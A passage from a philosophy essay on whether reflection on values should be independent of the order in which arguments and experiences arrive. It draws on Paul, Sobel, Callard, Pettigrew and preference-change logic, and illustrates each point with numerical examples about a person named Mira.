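If two copies of Mira disagree because they heard the same arguments in different orders, they can sometimes resolve the disagreement by reviewing all the arguments. This works only if they still judge by the same standards, and some experiences change a person's standards. L. A. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and love it, but they say no human can understand what it is like. Paul thinks relying on their word alone would be suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

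Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person what the experience is like, which they couldn't have known beforehand, and also changes what they care about. Tasting durian, a fruit whose flavour people struggle to describe, does only the first. Having a first child typically does both. People can't know beforehand what their attachment to that child will be like, and afterwards the child may matter more to them than anything they used to care about.

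Some philosophers doubt that parenthood is so hard to foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that this person may already have gone through the transformation, so having a child would not be transformative for them. Whether an experience is transformative can therefore depend on the person's earlier experiences.

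This alone needn't violate order-independence. If people learn the same thing from raising a sibling as from raising a child, they end up knowing it whichever comes first. Changes in what a person cares about are harder to reconcile with order-independence. Suppose Mira has a child and also spends a year working in a famine relief camp. If the child comes first, she spends the year missing her family and decides that she belongs with them. If the camp comes first, she comes to believe that strangers matter far more than she had thought, and she still gives away much of her income after the child is born.

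The remedies in earlier sections mostly had Mira keep a record of her inputs and process the whole record again, but the two Miras would now do this with different values. Lange's defence of Jeffrey conditioning suggests denying that a year in the camp is the same experience for a parent as for someone without children, so that the two orders contain different inputs. But if every such experience changes what all later experiences are, the requirement rules nothing out, just as it would if every input were labelled with its time of arrival.

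### Whether one judge could appreciate every life

An older debate about the good life centered on the same difficulty. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that full-information theories, which define a person's good by what they would want if fully informed, are unworkable. Connie Rosati also criticized these theories in a 1995 paper.

In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument as a series of choices. A judge who hasn't lived a life may not know enough about it, and one who remembers other lives may be biased by them. For example, one of Mira's possible lives might be as a nun who entered a convent at sixteen and never considered leaving. A judge who remembers being a surgeon can't live that life as the nun does.

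The remaining option is amnesia between lives, so that the order of the lives can't affect the verdict reached in each. The verdicts still have to be combined. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the judge living as a nun gives the convent 9 and surgery 3, while the judge living as a surgeon gives the convent 4 and surgery 8. Adding the scores favours the convent by 13 to 11. If one of the surgeon's points is worth two of the nun's, surgery wins by 19 to 17, and nothing in either life determines how much one's points are worth relative to the other's.

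Restoring all the memories at the end, as in Sobel's version, lets one judge compare the lives directly, but the judge's new perspective may distort the comparison. Sobel worried that someone who had known near-perfect lives might conclude that their ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might judge our own lives too harshly after a severe brain injury. The judge's perspective may also keep changing, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that favoring the judge's advice from any one moment would seem arbitrary. Their alternative, a parliament of different versions of the person, needs no amnesia, but no member will have lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the ones they missed.

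Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, describes two further arguments. One is that a person may have no reason to care what their informed self wants. The informed self needs empathy to understand how blunt remarks hurt other people. If the actual person has no empathy, the informed self's wishes may not move them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover would want it.

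Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. A person's tastes stay the same whether they eat liquorice or peach ice cream, but someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which of their own capacities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that they would have no stable personality with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that they are impossible.

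Anton Tupa, another defender of full-information theories, argues that a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. This would remove the problem of order, since the judge wouldn't have to live any of the lives. But if Paul is right about durian, someone could read everything written about the fruit and still not know how much they would like it.

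Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting rough results, as people do when comparing ice cream. Gwern similarly points out that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never makes mistakes, which no ethical system can guarantee. Even a utilitarian might have to decide what to do about a bomb that will explode if a certain computer program stops running, and no general method can predict whether a given program will stop.

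I think this reply is good if the judge is trying to find out something that is already true, but less good if the judge's verdict is what makes a life good for Mira. The philosopher David Enoch explains the difference with a watch. We have reason to keep its battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, even a watch with a weak battery would always be right.

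A more modest theory might require less information. Norlin suggests that Rosati could accept an adviser who knows only what the actual person is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that what an informed self could reliably convey to a person limits what it could reasonably want for them. Such limits make the adviser less alien, but they reintroduce order-dependence. What Mira can understand about parenthood depends on whether she already has a child, so the adviser's recommendations may depend on when she asks.

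### Insight or corruption

When an experience clearly changes someone's values, it may still be unclear whether they have learned something or been damaged. Carlsmith's two cases, mentioned in the opening section, illustrate the difficulty. In one, an altruist discovers that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would turn the altruist into one too. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. In the other, people who use a machine that produces bliss come to regard time in it as the highest good. The machine sends strong reward signals to the brain, but it does so in the same way as travel, good food or romantic love.

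In both cases, the person approves of the change afterwards. This proves little, because a corrupting experience could produce the same approval. Suppose Mira's dying father needs care for a year. If she reads the egoist novel before that year, she hires a nurse and is glad to have kept the time for herself. If she cares for him first and reads the novel afterwards, she finds it shallow. She approves of the order she followed either way, so her approval can't show which order was better.

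*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a case in which later approval seems an especially poor guide. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows she will probably love a child conceived now so much that she prefers having them to having any other. Her later preference would be sincere, but it seems a bad reason not to wait. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raise a similar concern about policies that nudge people toward certain choices. As Pettigrew explains, people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

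Carlsmith considers a different test, which is whether the process would have worked whatever its message. An orator who could convince people of anything would fail. But so would growing attached to whichever town one was raised in, which few would call brainwashing. The egoist novel might pass, since it may persuade readers only because of what it contains. The usual reason to distrust a process that could instil any belief is that it doesn't track the truth, but on an idealizing view there is no independent truth about value to track.

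A stricter test would require the person to approve of the change beforehand as well as afterwards. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness and has no time for frivolity, but he would like to be a little less serious. He expects to become more like his friend Gail if they spend more time together, and he welcomes this, so he meets the new requirement. The altruist doesn't want to become an egoist, so the change the novel causes fails the test. But the test gives a person's earlier self a veto. Someone brought up to despise foreigners could refuse to meet any because they might come to like them. And people often can't approve of a change beforehand because they don't yet understand the value they would acquire.

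### Working toward a value one doesn't yet understand

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, argues that people can rationally pursue values they can't yet appreciate. For example, a student takes a music class because she suspects that classical music has a value she can't yet appreciate. She pinches herself to stay awake during symphonies and arranges to meet a friend at a concert so that she won't go to a film instead. Callard calls this kind of effort *aspiration*.

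Callard's account responds to a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. If the student's new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already valued, but if it has no rational connection to them, the change just happened to her. Callard answers that the student is trying to live up to the music-lover she hopes to become, whose standards determine whether her efforts succeed. She acts on what Callard calls a *proleptic* reason. Part of it appeals to her now, such as the prospect of a good grade, but only her later self will fully understand the rest.

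On this account, order can matter without anyone being irrational. The student should give more weight to her opinion of a symphony after the class than before it, because the class taught her how to listen. The account also distinguishes her from the altruist, who neither wants to become an egoist nor works toward it. It is less helpful when someone could aspire to either of two things. Mira might try to become more impartial or more devoted to her family, and success in either might end her interest in the other. She would then judge the path she took by the values it gave her, and those values would justify it whichever path it was.

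Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, objects that ordinary reasons already explain these cases. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As running became easier, he noticed more to enjoy in it, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and those reasons changed over time. The music student can likewise have a rough idea of what she wants without needing a special kind of reason.

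This objection seems right about many cases, but the order of experiences still affects what a person comes to value. Someone who takes up running at twenty may acquire friends, habits and reasons that make other pursuits less attractive. Every step can be reasonable even though a different first step would have led to different values. The objection does remove the later self's special authority, so the fact that Mira will eventually hold a value gives her no reason to prefer the path that leads to it.

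### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person who expects to change as something like a group whose members disagree. Each past, present and future self has a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much that self values it. To decide, the person takes a weighted average of these numbers.

One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently values following her own direction enough that she would find police work frustrating. But people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs, and if she joins the police, she will probably come to enjoy it slightly more than she would enjoy conservation with her present values. Here is one way to put numbers on this (they are invented):

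| Career | Value to Aneri now | Value to Aneri later, if she chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservation | 7 | 7 |
| Police | 3 | 8 |

If her present self has weight *w* and her later self has weight 1 − *w*, conservation scores 7 and joining the police scores 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 5*w*. She should therefore join the police only if her present self has a weight below one fifth. In a University of Bristol summary of the project, Pettigrew describes finding the right weights as the book's major work.

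This method restores order-independence for a fixed set of selves, because an average doesn't depend on the order in which its terms are added. But if Mira has a child before working in the camp, her life contains different selves than if she works there first, so the averages may differ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports two objections from Paul. One is that the method treats a person's future selves as other people, when the difficulty was how to see them as oneself. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and tells his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. He would presumably give his rich future self no weight. The average can include that decision as a weight of zero, but it can't show whether he is right to do so.

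Paul also objects that the numbers may not be comparable between selves. Aneri's 8 as a police officer is higher than her present 7 only if both selves use the same scale. The same problem arose with the nun and the surgeon. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but whether any such method works is still an open question. The objection about scales seems the more serious of the two here, because without a common scale even agreed weights don't determine an answer.

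### Three reasons why order might matter

The order of experiences can matter because one experience is needed to understand another, because an experience changes the standard a person judges by, or because it damages their ability to judge. Requiring order-independence has a different effect in each case.

A poem about grief may mean nothing to someone who has never lost anyone, and a great deal to them after a death in the family. Write *p* for reading the poem and *g* for the loss. If the poem has no effect beforehand, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K*, and order-independence requires that

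(*K* ∗ *g*) ∗ *p* = (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *g* = *K* ∗ *g*

If a poem has no effect on someone who reads it before a loss, strict order-independence requires that it also have no effect on someone who reads it afterwards. The requirement would therefore prevent people from learning anything that requires preparation. The remedy is to let the person reread the poem. Someone who reads it both before and after the loss then ends up in the same state as someone who reads it only after, unless the first reading has a lasting effect, such as putting them off poetry.

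When an experience changes a person's standards, returning to earlier inputs may not help, because the person will judge them by the new standards. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will think the novel was not worth writing, however often she rereads it.

Order-independence doesn't forbid all such changes. Suppose Mira starts by giving equal weight to her family and to strangers. Having a child triples the weight of family, and working in the camp doubles the weight of strangers. The final ratio of family to strangers is 3 to 2 in either order. But if the camp has no effect on her once she is a parent, she ends at 3 to 1 when the child comes first. Order-independence would require each experience to change her values by the same factor whenever it occurs, as with Bayes factors. She couldn't learn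 from parenthood to see the camp differently, even if that would be an improvement.

Finally, some experiences damage judgment, but only some of these violate the order-independence requirement. If a stroke leaves someone with their existing opinions but unable to follow new arguments, arguments they heard before the stroke still influence them, while later ones have no effect. This violates the requirement, as it should. But if the bliss machine destroys all interest in anything else whenever someone enters it, arguments have no effect afterward, whether the person heard them before or after entering. The person ends up in the same state in either order, so this case satisfies the requirement even though the damage is worse.

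People may disagree about which of the three has happened. Someone who has used the bliss machine will probably call it a prerequisite for knowing how good bliss is, while their worried friends will think it has damaged their judgment. A partial check is to test abilities that don't depend on the disputed value. If the user can still follow an argument, explain accurately why they used to care about other things, and change their mind about unrelated questions, the machine probably hasn't disabled their judgment. It may have taught them how good bliss is, or simply made them value it more, and on an idealizing view it is hard to say how these differ.

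## Imposing order-independence on values

Whether reflection on values should be order-independent depends partly on what values are. A moral realist can apply the argument from total evidence directly, and people who aren't realists can still apply it to the factual side of their moral questions. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who takes his dog to the park for the dog's sake, not knowing that it is a simple robot without feelings. Whatever Alfred values, the order in which he learns the facts about the robot shouldn't affect his beliefs about what the walk achieves.

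The argument doesn't cover values themselves if the outcome of reflection is what makes them right. Someone might still apply order-independence to values, on the principle that ethics should use whatever standards of reasoning work in physics and mathematics, where people can check their answers. Carlsmith asks why anyone should accept this principle. Simplicity may be a virtue in science because the truth is often simple, but that is no reason to prefer simple values. Likewise, order-independence helps people find facts because the order in which they hear things usually carries no information about those facts, so it needs another defence where there are no independent facts to find.

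### Fairness, protection and Mira's own wishes

One defence appeals to fairness between possible selves. Mira starts with the same values and hears the same arguments whether Singer's or the one about close ties comes first, so neither of the two resulting Miras seems to have a better claim to speak for her. A procedure that uses only one order ignores the other Mira for no good reason.

But it would also be fair for Mira to draw the order at random. Each possible self would have the same chance, even though the result would still depend on the order. It is also unclear whether ignoring a merely possible Mira wrongs anyone. Few people would give an equal say to the self they would become after reading Carlsmith's egoist novel, so someone has to make a value judgment about which selves deserve fair treatment.

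A more practical reason to require order-independence is that it protects against manipulation. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* warns of "value attacks", in which outsiders simulate a person's reflection to try to influence its outcome. An attacker could try thousands of orders on a simulated Mira and use whichever produced the values they wanted, without telling her anything false. An order-independent rule would make this search useless, even if Mira couldn't tell an attacker from an honest adviser. However, shuffling the arguments would also stop the attacker and would require giving up much less. Order-independence would also prevent a good teacher from helping her by putting easy cases before hard ones.

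The defence of order-independence that best suits an idealizing view appeals to Mira's own wishes. She might be dismayed to learn that she gives away much of her income only because one book lay on top of another. If so, order-independence would make her, in Yudkowsky's phrase, more the person she wishes she were.

Carlsmith raises two difficulties for appeals of this kind. First, someone may want a colleague to suffer and also want to be rid of that desire. Both are desires, so it isn't obvious why the one about desires should take priority. Second, if Mira's present wishes determine the procedure, she can't later find fault with those wishes, yet people do reject procedures because of their results. If an order-independent procedure led her to give up her devotion to her son, she might reasonably blame the procedure. Many people also don't mind some accidents. Someone may know that they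 would have married another person if they had taken a different job, and still not want a procedure that corrects for this.

Asking what an idealized Mira would wish doesn't help much, since almost any idealization procedure would produce a Mira who approves of that procedure. Carlsmith doubts that any procedure is privileged once it goes beyond supplying full information, because each further requirement, such as a vivid imagination or a calm mood, brings in a value that the facts don't supply. Gloor adds that designing a reflection procedure already takes many judgment calls, and that someone qualified to make them may be equally qualified to adopt some moral convictions outright. Mira may be surer that she should put her son first than of any principle about order.

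These objections limit the appeal to Mira's wishes without refuting it. She has a reason to want order-independence only on subjects where she dislikes being moved by accident, and even there she has to weigh that reason against her other values.

### What theories of preference change imply about order

*Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, by van Benthem and Liu, surveys how logicians and decision theorists have also studied changes in preference directly. In 1995 Sven Ove Hansson adapted belief revision to preferences and distinguished four kinds of change, in which a person adopts a preference, drops one, gains an option or loses one. Adopting a preference means ending up with it, so the earlier proof about the success postulate applies here too. If Mira adopts a preference for donating her bonus over spending it on her family, and also adopts the opposite preference, the order must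 matter because she ends up with whichever preference she adopted last.

Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, contrast commands with suggestions, which are gentler. A command to take a trip works like lexicographic revision, ranking every possibility in which you take it above every possibility in which you stay at home. A suggestion only removes any judgment that staying at home is at least as good as the trip. If you were indifferent, you now prefer the trip, but if you couldn't compare the two, you still can't.

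If Mira hears one command to donate her bonus and another to spend it on her family, she ends up preferring whichever option was commanded last. Van Benthem and Liu object that such a rule "gears everything toward the last thing heard". If she hears two suggestions instead, each removes a preference in one direction, and she ends up unable to compare the options, whichever suggestion came first.

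The later survey connects these inputs to reasons. Placing a new reason above all her old ones has the same effect on Mira's preferences as a command, while placing it beside them, unranked, has the same effect as a suggestion. So if she always places new reasons side by side, her preferences won't depend on order. But she can then prefer one option to another only if no reason favours the second. A single opposing reason removes the preference, and no number of later reasons can restore it, so she would have no view on most hard questions.

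An obvious compromise is to let opposing preferences cancel out. Chomicki's *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* considers people who refine a search after seeing the results, such as someone who asks for the newest car of each make and then adds a preference for Volkswagens. One of his rules, *Pareto composition*, keeps each original or added preference unless the other set contains its opposite.

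This rule gives the same result for two inputs in either order, but order can matter once there are three. Suppose two friends tell Mira that donating is better and a third tells her that spending on her family is better. If the dissenter speaks last, the first two friends give her a single preference for donating, which the dissenter cancels, leaving her with no preference. If the dissenter speaks first or second, the first two opinions cancel out, and the last leaves her preferring to donate.

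Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002), in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, prove that only a priority rule satisfies certain natural conditions, similar to those the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed for voting. Such a rule works like prioritized merging, with lower-ranking preferences counting only where higher-ranking ones leave the choice open. It is order-independent if Mira ranks her arguments by quality, but she still needs a way to determine that ranking.

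In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's theory, as van Benthem and Liu describe it, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options are salient to them, and on a *weighing relation* that compares sets of properties. If arguments only make properties salient, their order doesn't matter, because Mira ends up with the same set of salient properties. But this works only if the weighing relation stays fixed, so an argument could make her notice that a donation saves a life but couldn't make her care more about saving lives than she did at the start.

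### Three ways to impose the requirement

Suppose Mira is dividing her spare income between strangers and her family. She starts by giving them equal weight, and then meets three arguments (the finding and the numbers are invented):

- **Pond:** Singer's story triples the weight she gives to strangers relative to family.
- **Ties:** The argument from close ties halves it.
- **Debunking:** Psychologists find that people react this strongly to any child they can picture, whether or not they owe the child anything. This removes the support that Pond gave, but is no reason to favour family.

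Left to herself, Mira ignores Pond if she already knows Debunking, but she does not reconsider Pond if she hears Debunking later. She ends with weights of 3 to 2 and gives strangers 60% if Pond comes before Debunking, but 1 to 2 and 33% if it comes after. The position of Ties makes no difference.

| Method | Strangers' share if Pond comes before Debunking | Strangers' share if Pond comes after Debunking |
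| --- | --- | --- |
| Mira's natural reactions | 60% | 33% |
| Fixed weights, Debunking has no effect of its own | 60% | 60% |
| Fixed weights, Debunking divides the ratio by 3 | 33% | 33% |
| Storing and recomputing | 33% | 33% |
| Averaging over all orders | 47% | 47% |

**Fixing the weights in advance.** Debunking alone gives Mira no reason to favour either side, so its natural weight is 1. But then it never changes the ratio, and she goes on relying on a story she knows is no guide to what she owes. She could instead let Debunking divide the ratio by 3, exactly cancelling Pond. This works when she hears all three arguments. But if she hears only Ties and Debunking, the share for strangers falls to 14%, although there was nothing to debunk.

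Mira can avoid both mistakes by fixing a weight for every combination of arguments, so that Pond counts alone but not alongside Debunking. Ten arguments form 1,023 combinations, and she would have to assess them all before she started. She also can't assess an argument that nobody has thought of. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues criticize models of rational action that start with a complete list of states and actions, because preferences can change when unforeseen possibilities appear. If Mira chooses a weight for a new argument when it appears, she will choose it using values that earlier arguments have shaped.

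Mira could instead keep every argument and, whenever a new one arrives, reassess them all together, starting from her original values. She first discards any argument that another undermines, then applies the rest. Debunking removes Pond, which leaves only Ties to apply, so she gives strangers 33%.

This method deals best with the debunking argument, but it requires a complete record. Van Benthem and Liu point out that no change to preferences alone corresponds to deleting a reason, since people can have the same preferences for different reasons. The method also takes more work. If ten arguments arrive one at a time, Mira makes 55 assessments instead of 10.

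A larger problem is that she must always reason from her original values. If she recomputes at forty from the values she had at eighteen, nothing she has learned about what matters will count unless she can write it down as an argument. A year spent caring for her father may have made her a better judge, but she has to go back to judging as she did before. If she starts instead from the values she had after that year, the result again depends on which arguments she heard before then.

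Recomputing can also hide a dependence on an arbitrary order. Suppose Mira files her notes alphabetically and, after each new argument, clears her mind and rereads them all, reacting as she naturally does. The order in which the arguments arrived no longer matters, so she satisfies the requirement. She reads Debunking before Pond and gives strangers 33%. But if she had filed the pond story under "Child", she would have read it first and given them 60%.

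**Averaging over all orders.** Strangers get 60% in half of the six orders and 33% in the other half, so the average is about 47%. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 orders. A person can live through only one of them, but an idealization procedure could simulate copies of Mira considering the arguments in a few thousand random orders and closely estimate the average. Gloor warns that the copies may not always want to cooperate.

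No order leads Mira to 47%. Splitting the difference may be reasonable when neither side has made a mistake, but here half the copies rely on a story they have since learned to distrust, and the average gives their mistake as much influence as the correction. The result also depends on whether she averages percentages or ratios. The ratios are 3/2 and 1/2, so their average is 1, which would give strangers 50%.

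Averaging is harder still when views aren't numbers. Suppose a third of the orders convince Mira both that distance makes no moral difference and that letting someone die can be as bad as killing them. Another third convince her only of the first claim, and the rest only of the second. If the copies vote, a majority accepts each claim, but a majority also rejects the claim that both are true. Their combined view is then inconsistent, even though each copy's own view is consistent.

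### What a manipulator can still do

Suppose Mira stores and recomputes, and someone wants to change how much she gives. Once she has heard all the arguments, their order gives that person no advantage, but there are other ways to influence her.

| What the manipulator does | Strangers' share |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33% |
| Leaves out Debunking | 60% |
| Rewords Ties as a story about her own son, so that it divides the ratio by 4 | 20% |
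| Presents Ties in two versions that she counts separately | 20% |
| Raises her to give strangers four times the weight of family at the start | 67% |

Leaving out Debunking has the same effect on Mira as presenting it after Pond had on the version of her who never went back. Deadlines can also restore the power a manipulator gets from setting the order. The requirement only compares people who have heard the same arguments, so if Mira must act after hearing five arguments out of ten, whoever sets the order chooses which of the 252 possible sets of five she hears.

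Gloor describes other influences that don't depend on order. Someone searching for widely persuasive arguments may find some that work by exploiting features of the human mind, such as a novel in the style of *Atlas Shrugged* that convinces almost everyone. Companions may sway a person who sympathizes with them or wants to impress them. A comfortable retreat with the outside world on pause may also make a person less likely to devote their life to solving a problem, because nobody needs urgent help.

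Still, taking away a manipulator's control of order weakens them, because some of their other tricks become easier to undo. If Mira discovers the missing debunking argument years later, recomputing takes her from 60% to 33%, whereas her natural reactions would leave her at 60%. Other people can also check a list of arguments for gaps and repeats, which is easier than working out whether someone chose a particular sequence to mislead her. Wording and starting values are harder to correct, because there may be no neutral version to compare them with.

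### Weaker requirements

Full order-independence can prevent people from learning things that require preparation. A weaker version applies only to arguments that aren't prerequisites for one another. Suppose Mira's ten arguments consist of five pairs, and she needs the first argument in each pair to understand the second. Of the 3,628,800 possible orders, 113,400 put the first argument before the second in every pair, and the weaker version requires only these to lead to the same result.

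So it matters who decides what counts as a prerequisite. Someone could claim that Mira can't hear the pond story properly until she knows about the debunking argument, and then all the permitted orders lead to 33%. Someone else could claim that she can't understand the debunking argument until she has felt the force of the pond story, and then all the permitted orders lead to 60%. In both cases Mira passes the weaker test without changing her habit of never going back, which caused the problem.

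It would help to define a prerequisite more strictly, as something Mira needs in order to understand an argument, not to accept it. To test for this, two copies of her could each hear a different one of the arguments and summarize it for one of its defenders. If the defenders accept both summaries, neither argument is a prerequisite for the other. This test works less well for experiences such as grief, which people may not be able to summarize.

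Another version allows different orders to lead to different conclusions, but lets Mira act only on what all the orders support. In the example, every order gives strangers at least 33% and family at least 40%. She can spend those amounts now and postpone deciding on the remaining 27%. She gives up little this way, but it doesn't help if she has to decide about the remainder too.

Mira could also let order matter whenever she can give a reason for it. If swapping two arguments changes the result, she has to explain why one order is better without relying on its conclusion. Ten arguments form only 45 pairs to check, although the effect of a swap may depend on what she heard before it. In her example, only swapping Pond and Debunking changes the result, and one order is worse because she failed to reconsider Pond. She can correct that mistake without adopting a general rule about order. For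 Singer's argument and the argument from close ties, she may find no such explanation. She would then know that her view depends on an accident of order, but not which of the two views to keep.
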